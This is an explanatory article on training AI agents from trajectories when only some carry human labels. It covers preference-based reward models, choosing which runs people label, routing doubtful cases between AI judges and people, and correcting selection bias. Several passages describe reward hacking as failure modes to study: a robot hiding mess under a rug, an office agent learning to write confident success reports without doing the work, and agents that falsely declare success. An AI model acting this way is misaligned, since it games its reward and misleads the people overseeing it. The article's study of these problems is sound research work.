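# Training on trajectories when only some carry human labels: partial labelling, existing labels, and simulated or generated data

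## The problem: many trajectories, few human judgements

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as clicking through software, writing and running code, or moving a robot arm. Developers train agents largely by trial and error. The agent attempts tasks thousands of times, and after each batch an algorithm makes the actions that worked more likely. A program can check which attempts worked for some tasks, for example by running tests on the agent's code. For many others, the only reliable way is for a person to look at what the agent did, and people do this far more slowly than agents act. A family of methods deals with this shortage of human judgements by having people judge a small part of the agent's behaviour and using much more of it for training. Most of these methods began in robotics and simulated control and have since moved to language models.

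### One office task, and the terms for it

Suppose a company has an agent that operates a desktop computer, and an employee types, "Move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday and tell everyone on the invitation." The agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it reports that it has finished. The record of the whole run, every screen and every action, is a trajectory. Papers on reinforcement learning also call one run an episode or a rollout. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of computer-using agents, also includes the agent's written reasoning in the trajectory, and its runs go up to 100 steps. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the eight steps in which the agent fills in the email's recipients.

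A label is a judgement that someone attaches to a trajectory or segment. It can be a score, a success mark, a written critique ("left out the two external guests") or a preference between two attempts. A success mark on the whole run is fairly quick to give but doesn't show which steps were good. Marking single steps does show this but takes much more work. Step marks can't simply be derived from a success mark, because an agent can open the wrong calendar, go back, and still move the right meeting. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for automatic judges of such agents, annotators marked bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones.

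The policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. In current agents it is a large neural network, and training changes it. A reward model is another network, which developers train on labels to predict how good people would judge a trajectory to be. The true reward is the standard that the reward model should match, here whatever a careful employee would conclude after opening the calendar and checking the sent mail. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this division between reward model and policy as separating what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. The separation is useful because a trained reward model can rate trajectories that no person has looked at.

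### How much judgement reinforcement learning consumes

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy produces a batch of trajectories, each trajectory receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions from high-reward trajectories become more probable and actions from low-reward ones less so. The new policy then produces the next batch. *ROSE* (2026) describes how training for language-model agents commonly starts several attempts from the same initial state, so that the algorithm can compare attempts at the same task. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains a planner for robots, uses 64 such groups of six attempts in each round, or 384 trajectories a round and 2,304 over the six rounds behind the reported result. A group whose six attempts all earn the same reward provides no training signal and is dropped.

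That is a modest training run, and every one of those trajectories needs a reward. For their benchmark, Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,128 trajectories, and two senior reviewers settled the quarter on which the annotators disagreed. Including a further check of the hardest cases, the work took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, labelling 2,304 office trajectories would take some 1,630 hours, which is most of one person's working year.

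Other estimates are similar. *Counsel* (2026) reports 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory for annotators who only review errors that a model has already flagged. *MAADBench* (2026), drawing on an earlier annotation project, gives 35 minutes for a first annotator and 115 person-minutes once four people have verified the result, which comes to $38 at $20 an hour. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports producing computer-use trajectories for about $0.60 each. Labelling a trajectory therefore costs roughly sixty times as much as producing one, although the tasks behind the two figures differ. The labelling estimates are also for benchmark-quality labels, and quicker ones are probably good enough for training. But Sun and colleagues put the demand from evaluation, data selection and training at millions of judgements, and even at a tenth of their labelling time, a million judgements would occupy 35 people for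 a year.

### From preferences to a reward

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. The Bradley-Terry model (1952) turns such choices into a training signal for a network. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to pairs of trajectory segments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the same equation to fit a reward model for self-driving cars.

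The reward model gives every step a number. Write R(A) for the sum over attempt A and R(B) for the sum over attempt B. The probability that a person prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose an agent makes two attempts at the meeting task. In attempt A it moves the meeting and writes to everyone, but in attempt B it forgets the external guests. The reward model currently gives A a sum of 3.0 and B a sum of 2.0, and this difference of 1.0 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. The loss, which training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person prefers B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training raises the sum of the preferred attempt and lowers the other. The strength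 of this adjustment equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the person did not make, which is 0.27 if the person prefers A and 0.73 if the person prefers B. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore produces an adjustment almost three times as strong as one that agrees with it.

Only the difference between the sums enters the formula. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73, so preferences don't determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the rewards before using them. The label also applies to the sum, so the network has to divide the credit among the steps, and with few labels it can do so badly. If the preferred attempts all happened to contain long emails, the network may assign to length the reward that should have gone to the guest list.

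The plain formula also assumes that when one attempt is much better, people almost never choose the worse one by mistake. At a difference of 10, a single careless click produces a loss of 10 and a large update in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which caps the loss at about 3.

### The 2016 formulation: some rewards visible, others hidden

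Paul Christiano, first author of that preference paper, had already framed this shortage as a learning problem in a 2016 essay called *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward in only some episodes, but it has to do well in all of them. The episodes with visible rewards are either picked at random or requested by the agent, which then tries to make few requests.

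Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, built on the essay in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and tied it to a problem they called scalable oversight. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training episode, so training relies on signals that are easy to observe, such as whether the user looks happy or whether dirt is visible. A robot that learns from those signals alone may well learn to hide the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggest keeping a small number of thorough evaluations and letting the agent learn which of the easily observed signals predict them, and under what conditions. Hiding the mess breaks the link between those signals and the thorough evaluation, so they expect a well-trained agent to avoid it. That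 seems right only if the robot hides the mess in some of the inspected episodes, because otherwise the agent has no evidence that the link ever breaks.

They also proposed judging a method against two baselines. The lower baseline is an ordinary algorithm that discards the unlabelled episodes and learns slowly from the labelled ones. The upper baseline is the same algorithm with a reward on every episode. The simplest test they proposed shows the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a toy control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and measures whether learning is nearly as fast as when every episode's reward is shown. A claim that a method saves labels needs both comparisons, since a method can easily beat the lower baseline and still fall well short of the upper one.

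An episode without a reward can still be useful. A reward model can estimate the missing reward, and training may later use that estimate as a pseudo-label, treating it as if a person had given it. The episode also records how the environment responded to each action, which is useful even without a reward. For example, an agent can learn from unjudged runs that deleting a calendar entry sends a cancellation notice.

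The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, so a person may be unable to judge even one trajectory properly. In the 2016 problem, a person could judge any given trajectory but has too many to get through. The distinction is not always clear, since the annotators in *OSReward* disagreed on a quarter of their cases.

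Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, offered what they believed was the first practical algorithm for the problem, though they changed it slightly so that the reward is available in some settings and missing in others. A self-driving car, for example, might have it on closed courses but not on city streets. For the office agent, this would mean labelling only runs in a test office with a dummy calendar, rather than one run in ten wherever it happens. This is harder because none of the labels come from the situations in which the agent will work.

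Their method, S3G, first trains a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled settings and records its trajectories as demonstrations of good behaviour. It then runs a new policy in the unlabelled settings, fits a reward model that rates the demonstrations above the new policy's attempts, improves the policy against that reward model, and repeats the cycle. This closely resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, except that the examples come from the agent's own earlier runs.

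They tested S3G on four simulated tasks. In one, a cheetah-like robot had to jump a wall, and the reward was available when the wall was 0.2 metres high (the labelled setting) but not when it was 0.5 metres high (the unlabelled setting). Across a range of wall heights, a policy trained only in the labelled setting succeeded 56% of the time. Fitting a reward model to the labelled setting and then training in the unlabelled one raised this to 73%. S3G reached 79%, and training with the true reward in every setting reached 86%. S3G also beat the label-only policy on the other three tasks: 79% against 65% for steering around an obstacle, 98% against 75% for a two-jointed arm, and 92% against 69% for the same arm with camera input.

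So unlabelled experience helped in all four tasks. It is less certain how much of the gain came from better information about the goal. On the obstacle task, S3G scored more than twice as high as the policy that had the true reward everywhere (36%), which suggests that the true reward was hard to learn from there and that S3G's substitute was easier for the algorithm to optimise. A program, not a person, computed all the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when labels contain human mistakes.

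### Where the trajectory comes from, and where the label comes from

Developers can save human effort in three ways. They can have people label some of the trajectories and also train on the unlabelled ones. They can reuse labels that people gave earlier for another purpose. Or they can obtain trajectories from a simulator or a generative model.

Existing data and simulated data don't necessarily include human judgements, so it is easy to overrate how much they help here. Leike and colleagues point to the huge stock of existing film and prose as evidence of what people want, but most of it has no usable labels, and they estimate that annotating about 500,000 hours of film would cost $50 million. A simulator by itself saves time and reduces the need for robots, but it gives people even more trajectories to judge. It reduces the need for human judgement when a program can determine the answer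 from the simulator's internal state, for instance by checking whether the simulated calendar now shows the meeting on Friday.

It helps to separate who or what produced a trajectory from who or what labelled it, since any combination is possible, even within one project. Christiano and colleagues ran their agents in simulators and had contractors compare clips of the agents' behaviour. In parallel experiments on the same tasks, they replaced the contractors with a scripted teacher, a program that answers from a known scoring rule. In DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, people give feedback on synthetic behaviour that the agent has never carried out, so that it can learn about unsafe states without visiting them.

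| Source of the trajectory | A person labels it | A program or model labels it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts in real software | Sun and colleagues: benchmark of 1,019 runs with human verdicts | Sun and colleagues: training set of about 100,000 judgements, with no new human labels |
| The agent acts in a simulator | Christiano and colleagues: contractors compare short clips | Christiano and colleagues: scripted teacher; Finn and colleagues: programmed reward |
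| A generative model produces it | DeepMind: feedback on hypothetical behaviour | Leike and colleagues: proposal that a reward model rate imagined futures during planning |

The columns and the rows introduce different errors. A model that labels real runs can get the verdict wrong even though the events are genuine. Sun and colleagues found that automatic judges err mostly towards leniency, accepting runs in which the agent declares success but has failed. With generated trajectories, the verdict can fit the events shown while the events themselves are unrealistic. A world model, a network that predicts what happens next, may simulate an office where an email to a misspelled address still arrives. A person who watches that run will see every guest receive the message and will reasonably mark it as a success.

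## Choosing which trajectories people should label

Suppose the company with the office agent has recorded 10,000 trajectories, and an annotator needs 7.5 minutes to label one, much less than the 43 minutes per trajectory spent on the *OSReward* benchmark. Labelling them all would still take 1,250 hours, or about eight months of full-time work for one person. Labelling 500 would take 62.5 hours, or under two weeks. The company therefore has to decide which 500 to label and what the annotator should record about each.

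### What each form of label costs

Marking every step of an episode takes more work than marking the whole episode once, but gives more information. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained reward models for a simulated robot arm from each kind of mark. Across four tasks, they used either 957 successful episodes with a single mark each or 110 episodes with a mark on every step. With enough episode marks, the best method for using them produced policies as good as those from step marks. In that setup, one episode with step marks was worth about nine with a single mark, so step marks save time only if they take less than nine times as long. A program supplied all the marks, so the experiment doesn't show how long people would take. The step marks also recorded only whether the arm had finished the task yet. A person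 could supply them by noting one moment in the video, which is much faster than judging each click of an office agent.

People can compare short segments quickly. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds and got an answer every three to five seconds. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and teaching one task took hundreds or thousands of answers, or between half an hour and five hours of human time. To compare two whole office runs, an annotator has to check both, so a preference takes roughly twice as long as a success mark. The extra time is worthwhile when both attempts succeed or both fail, because their success marks would be identical. For text, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per human preference, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for some 40,000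 samples.

A written critique can describe the error and how to fix it, unlike a numerical score. It also takes the longest to produce, and an ordinary reward model can't learn from it until a person or another model has converted the text into a score. A project can also combine different forms of label. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) treats the split between correct answers and preferences as a missing-data problem, and its method learns from the data how to divide a fixed budget between them. Its guarantees cover statistical estimates but not the performance of a trained policy.

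### Rules for choosing

Random selection gives each of the 10,000 trajectories a 5% chance of a label. The labelled set then resembles the pool. If 80% of all runs succeed, the success rate among 500 labelled ones will usually be within 3.5 percentage points of 80%. But random selection labels few rare cases. If 100 of the runs involve cancelling a meeting with an outside client, only about five of them will get a label.

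Stratified selection splits the pool by a recorded property, such as the type of task or the length of the run, then draws a set number at random from each group. The company could take 40 of the 100 cancellation runs. The method works only for differences that someone thought of in advance.

Ensemble disagreement chooses pairs without such a list. The developer trains several reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels collected so far, and each model predicts which of two attempts people would prefer. People then label the pairs on which the predictions vary most, the rule Christiano and colleagues used. Suppose three models put the probability that people prefer attempt A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and a label will show which model is nearest the truth. If all three models give 0.5 for another pair, the average is the same, but people may like the two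 attempts about equally, and a label would then be close to random. Entropy, a simpler and common rule, uses one prediction and picks the pairs nearest 0.5, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

Expected information gain puts a number on the difference. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

gain = H(average of p₁ … pₙ) − average of H(p₁) … H(pₙ)

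where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 the gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits, and for three predictions of 0.5 it is zero. Near certainty it ranks pairs differently from plain disagreement. Two models at 0.01 and 0.21 differ by exactly as much as two models at 0.40 and 0.60, yet a label on the first pair yields 0.089 bits and a label on the second only 0.029.

A label can be informative without being useful, for example when it shows which of two mistakes is worse but the agent no longer makes either. Christiano and colleagues therefore say the ideal is to choose queries by their expected value of information, which counts only information that would improve the result, but they did not implement this. Other methods borrow criteria from the statistical design of experiments, such as choosing the queries that most reduce overall uncertainty about a model's parameters.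 In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that these criteria don't suit preference data, and they report that their two algorithms need fewer labels.

All these scores rate one pair at a time, so the 50 highest-scoring pairs may be near-copies of one odd calendar error, and the first few labels would make the rest redundant. A diversity rule uses a network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, then repeatedly picks the trajectory farthest from those already picked. Used alone, it also picks freak runs, such as one where the screen went blank. BAL-PM, one of the methods compared in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), combines disagreement between models with prompt diversity.

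These rules choose among existing trajectories, but a simulator or world model can also generate new ones for people to label.

### When active selection beats random choice

Active selection takes computing time and adds complexity, so it is worth using only if it works better than random selection with the same number of labels. Results are mixed, and Christiano and colleagues found that their disagreement rule made performance worse on some tasks.

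*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules for language models over four rounds of labelling and training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one model started at 23.5% correct. After four rounds it reached 34.6% with random selection, 36.6% with entropy, and 39.4% with a rule that combined entropy and the model's certainty about which answer is better. The combined rule reached 35.9% after three rounds, so it needed about a quarter less labelling to beat random selection's final score. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, random selection was slightly ahead after the first round, with 11.4% against 11.0% to 11.3% for the three active rules.

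*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar combined rule and found almost no benefit. It used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and draws those pairs from the model's latest responses. The model wrote several responses to each prompt. The active rule kept the prompts with the most uncertain responses, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The tests covered helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction-following, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the active rule had no statistically significant advantage under any of the judges compared, and it did worse than random selection when GPT-5-mini supplied the labels.

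Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When the model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed completely, which lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own fresh responses are already so informative that choosing among them at random works nearly as well as active selection. That explanation fits their tasks, where training mostly adjusts style, better than it fits maths problems that the model usually gets wrong. They also object that active selection made each cycle take 20 times as long, but they measured this with automatic judges that answer almost at once. The slowdown matters less for human labelling, because a few more minutes of computing add relatively little when a person needs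 7.5 minutes per label. Neither study used new human labels, and neither gives reason to expect a large saving from the choice of selection rule alone.

### Routing the doubtful cases to people

Whichever 500 trajectories the company picks, 9,500 remain without a human label. An AI judge can label those cheaply. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic preference at one to two cents, including generating the text. Routing combines the two sources by having the AI judge label the easy cases and people label the doubtful ones.

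*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having GPT-4o label every pair of responses in a dataset. It trains a reward model on those labels and computes, for each pair, how far the model scores GPT-4o's preferred response above the other. A large positive gap means the label fits a pattern found across the dataset, while a gap near or below zero suggests a mistake. The method automatically flips the labels with the most negative gaps and sends people the pairs with the next-lowest gaps. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with large gaps, leaving out many of the doubtful labels in between. The cycle then repeats.

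On a dataset of conversations, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the conversation data and compared their responses with those of the starting model. The policy trained on routed labels won 58.1% of the comparisons, compared with 52.5% for the policy trained with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs and 55.7% for the policy trained with human labels on every pair.

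These results are weaker evidence about the value of choosing the right cases than they appear to be. In a test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the conversations rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. When Xu and colleagues kept the targeted human labels but stopped repeating them and stopped dropping doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%. Most of the gain therefore depends on how training uses the labels. The random baseline, as they describe it, simply mixes human labels into the AI ones, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

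The "human" labels also came from the existing datasets, but a reward model trained on all of them had flipped 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. RLTHF's reward models were therefore judged against labels that another reward model had helped to set, and that process required the full set of human labels. A project that starts with no labels would probably need people to label more than 6 or 7% of its data.

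When people want different things, the choice of which comparisons they label also determines whose preferences the policy learns. Ding and colleagues simulate a population of users, ask for the true preference on 20% of the comparisons, and use an AI model's predictions for the rest. To estimate the squared error of each AI label, the method treats the average prediction of three other models as the true probability. If the AI label is 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the expected error is 0.57. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The method therefore gives a confident label that other models contradict higher priority for replacement with the true preference than an unsure one.

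It then gives extra weight to users whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly. At the strongest setting in the main experiments, a user with a label quality of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as one at 0.9. Policies trained this way closed 75 to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between policies trained only on AI labels and those trained only on true labels. However, the users and their preferences in that training were synthetic, and the labels came from a stored dataset.

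### Where to set the threshold

A more common way to find doubtful cases is to use the AI judge's stated confidence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant strategy for sharing labelling between people and language models, and cites earlier work in which it cut costs by 50 to 96%. The developer still has to set the confidence level above which to accept a verdict.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the confidence threshold for accepting a model's verdict so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate chosen in advance. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the cases. People could label the rest.

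*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to decide who labels each case. A fast model labels the least uncertain cases, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. The method collects true labels for a random subset of a calibration set, uses them to compute an upper bound on the error for each pair of thresholds, and picks the lowest-cost pair whose bound stays within the limit. On a set of maths problems, this cut the cost by 78.5% with errors below 5%. The experiment used the benchmark's stored answers in place of human annotators, and the guarantee holds only for new cases that resemble the calibration set.

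A small calibration set is enough if the developer chooses the threshold cautiously. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a cheap judge with GPT-6 Astra, which handles the doubtful cases in place of people. A developer who picks the threshold that looks best on about 100 labels from the task has about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring a lower confidence bound to pass instead reduces that risk to about 5%.

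How much this saves depends on the task. The pair of judges sent 31% of comparisons to GPT-6 Astra on familiar benchmarks, but 74% on two new sets where the answer had to be worked out.

A judge can be confident and wrong, so its confidence doesn't always show which trajectories need a human label. Li and colleagues found that confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. When judging prose without a reference text, every language-model judge they tested performed near chance but was still confident. An office agent's cheerful final report could mislead a judge in the same way. *CoAct* uses part of the labelling budget to check confident cases. The model answers each question several times, and if most answers agree, the method normally accepts the majority answer as a pseudo-label. But because a model can repeat the same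 wrong answer on unfamiliar material, an expert also checks the accepted questions that least resemble those already verified.

People aren't always reliable on the doubtful cases either. Two annotators in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of 50 summary comparisons, so it may be worth having a second person label these cases. Annotators should also judge before they see the AI's label. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a study in which seeing the label made annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their answers closer to the model's.

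Adding human labels without routing may not help. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and synthetic data, with 95 to 99% of the money going to human data. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For one model that summarised posts, the mixtures won 52 to 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. This isn't a test of routing, because no rule sent people to the cases the AI judge had got wrong. A language model also scored the results, which may favour policies trained on another language model's preferences.

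### How selection biases the labelled set

Every rule except plain random selection produces a labelled set that differs from the pool. Suppose 800 of 1,000 trajectories are short, and 90% of those succeed. The other 200 are long, and 40% of those succeed. The company finds the long trajectories more interesting, so it labels a random 50% of them and a random 10% of the short ones.

| | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
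|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 (80%) |
| Labelled trajectories | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Successes among them | 72 | 40 | 112 (62%) |
| Weight of each label | 10 | 2 | |
| Weighted successes | 720 | 80 | 800 (80%) |

The labels give a success rate of 62% when the true rate is 80%. Inverse-probability weighting repairs this by dividing each label by its chance of selection. A short run had a chance of 0.1, so its label counts ten times, for itself and nine unlabelled runs like it. A long run had a chance of 0.5 and counts twice. For N trajectories, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and pᵢ the chance of selection, the estimate is

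success rate = (1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over the labelled trajectories

This is right on average because a trajectory enters the sum with probability pᵢ and then contributes yᵢ/pᵢ, so its expected contribution is yᵢ. Zeng and colleagues estimate the error of each pair of thresholds in the same way.

Selection bias matters most for averages, such as a success rate or the measured accuracy of an AI judge. A judge's measured accuracy will be too low if the labelled set is full of doubtful cases. A reward model is less affected if its input includes the feature used to select the runs. For example, if runs were selected by length and long runs succeed 40% of the time in the pool, they also succeed 40% of the time in the labelled set.

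When some trajectories have a very small chance of being labelled, weighting lets a single wrong label change the estimate a lot. In the example, one wrong label on a short run moves the estimate by one percentage point. If the company had labelled only 1% of the short runs, each of those labels would count as 100 trajectories, and one mistake would move the estimate by ten points.

Reweighting doesn't work when nobody knows the chance of selection, as with voluntary user ratings. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 runs succeed, and that 2% of satisfied users leave a rating but 20% of dissatisfied ones do. The company receives 16 good ratings and 40 bad ones, so the success rate appears to be 29%. Weights of 50 and 5 would restore the 80%, but the company can't work them out because it doesn't know how many of the users who left no rating were satisfied. The same 56 ratings would arise if every user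 were equally likely to respond and the agent succeeded only 29% of the time. Collecting more such ratings doesn't show which explanation is right.

A chance of zero is just as bad, because there is no label to weight. If the company labels only short runs, it will measure a success rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 72% (if every long run fails) to 92% (if every long run succeeds). Active selection often creates this problem, because a rule that picks the 500 highest-scoring trajectories gives every other trajectory no chance of being labelled.

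The usual remedy is to reserve part of the labelling budget for a random sample. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that methods for correcting the bias of automatic scores typically rely on human labels for a random subset. If the company first picks 100 of its 500 trajectories at random from the whole pool, then lets the active rule pick the rest, the labels on those 100 alone will usually give the success rate to within about eight percentage points.

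## Training the policy when most trajectories have no label

Once people have labelled 500 of the company's 10,000 office trajectories, the training algorithm can discard the other 9,500, score them with a reward model trained on the 500, or give them all the lowest possible reward, as if every run had failed.

Discarding the unlabelled runs introduces no wrong labels, but it loses what they record about how the environment responds to actions. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of extra data on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze. A policy trained only on 10,000 labelled steps from an expert scored 17.2, on a scale where 100 is the best possible. Adding a large set of recordings with their true rewards raised the score to 83.1. In a larger maze, the two scores were 0.7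 and 50.2. A developer with an unlabelled pool doesn't have those true rewards, so the gain depends on how well a substitute for them works.

### Scoring unlabelled behaviour with a reward model

Christiano and colleagues scored everything with a reward model and kept retraining it as the policy changed. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The reward model gives each step a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total.
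2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the new trajectories, and a person says which clip is better.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the policy continues training against the updated model.

The policy gets a reward for all of its behaviour, although people see very little of it. In an Atari run of 50 million steps, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they watched at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total.

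The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the scripted teacher, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually leads to reward later. The Atari games were harder. Scripted labels matched or came close to the true reward on BeamRider and Pong but not on Breakout or Space Invaders, and the policy trained with human labels failed to clear the first level of Qbert. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

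Christiano and colleagues also removed a hidden source of supervision. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode can end when the robot falls over, so a policy could learn that falling is bad without any label. If the environment still contains such signals, it is hard to judge whether a method has really saved labels.

Choosing queries by disagreement had mixed results, but collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. On Pong, a policy trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

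This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising beyond some point in training while the true reward falls. A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of behaviour in its labelled data. Training moves the policy towards whatever the model rates highly, including behaviour it overrates. Suppose that in the company's 500 labelled runs, the agent wrote a confident final report only when it had done the work. The reward model may then associate confident reports with success, and the policy may learn to write them without sending any email.

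Fresh labels correct this because people then judge what the current policy does. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons less often as training went on. On Atari, the labelling rate had fallen to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. They trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that old labels didn't outweigh new ones.

Updating the reward model also makes its earlier scores out of date. Christiano and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn from newly collected trajectories and then discard them. Such algorithms need a great deal of new experience. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times, but each step's reward comes from whichever version of the reward model was current when the step was stored.

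*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by rescoring the whole buffer after every update of the reward model, which takes computing time but no human time. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.9 to runs in which the office agent sent invitations without checking the date, and a later one, trained with new labels, gives them 0.2. Without rescoring, the algorithm would learn from old runs that skipping the check is worth 0.9 and from new ones that it is worth 0.2.

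PEBBLE also lets the robot explore before anyone labels anything, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show more than random twitching, so people have something to compare. On three simulated running and walking tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm. That version received up to 2,100 answers but fell short of the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. On the four-legged walking task, rescoring alone improved PEBBLE's performance substantially, and the early exploration improved it further.

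Those comparisons used a teacher that never makes mistakes. The trials with people were small, and Lee and colleagues gave the answers themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a similar robot, though the set-ups differed. In another trial, 200 human answers trained a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after a hand-written reward had given it the maximum score for walking on one.

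### Learning from recordings alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset. It is used when the agent can't keep acting while it learns, either because mistakes could do serious harm or because only recordings are available. The policy produces no new trajectories for people to judge during training, so these algorithms usually keep it close to the recorded behaviour, where the reward estimates are more trustworthy.

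Konyushkova and colleagues used this approach for the simulated robot arm described earlier. They trained a reward model on a few marked episodes, used it to score about 8,000 recorded episodes per task, and trained a policy on the scored episodes. A policy that only imitated the marked successes scored between one-third and two-thirds as high as one trained with true rewards.

A reward model trained only on episodes with step marks was unreliable when just 16 to 47 episodes per task were marked. When the unlabelled episodes were added to its training data with every step marked zero, policies trained with the reward model scored close to policies trained on the true reward, and using eight times as many step marks made little difference. Without the unlabelled episodes, more marks helped, but seldom enough to reach similar scores.

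Many of those zeros belonged to successful episodes. Only a random 1 in 128 successes was marked, so the recordings must have contained thousands of unmarked ones. But an episode could last up to 400 steps and ended 20 steps after the arm finished its task, so zero was the correct mark for most steps, even in many of the successful episodes.

A single label for a whole episode doesn't show when success began, so the starting time had to be guessed. The method that matched step-level labels in the earlier comparison first assumed the same starting time in every labelled episode. It then split the data in half and used a model trained on each half to correct the labels in the other. These corrections are a form of pseudo-label.

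How much the errors in the learned rewards mattered depended on the algorithm used to train the policy. CRR, which imitates recorded actions and uses the rewards only to weight them, scored close to what it did with the true rewards. D4PG failed completely with the same learned rewards, although it had learned something on every task from the true ones.

The method also needed labels for choosing between candidate reward models. Konyushkova and colleagues marked a further 325 episodes across the four tasks for this purpose, about three times the 110 that supplied step marks for training. A project that copies the method needs both sets of labels, or a way to choose the model that takes less labelling.

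### Giving every unlabelled trajectory the lowest reward

Yu and colleagues found that an offline algorithm often doesn't need a reward model. They kept the true rewards on the labelled data, gave every unlabelled step the lowest reward the task allows, and trained on both sets together. If a success is worth one and a failure zero, this mislabels only the successes, so the share of wrong labels equals the success rate of the unlabelled data. If 5% of the company's 9,500 unlabelled runs succeeded, 475 labels would be wrong. If 60% succeeded, 5,700 would be wrong.

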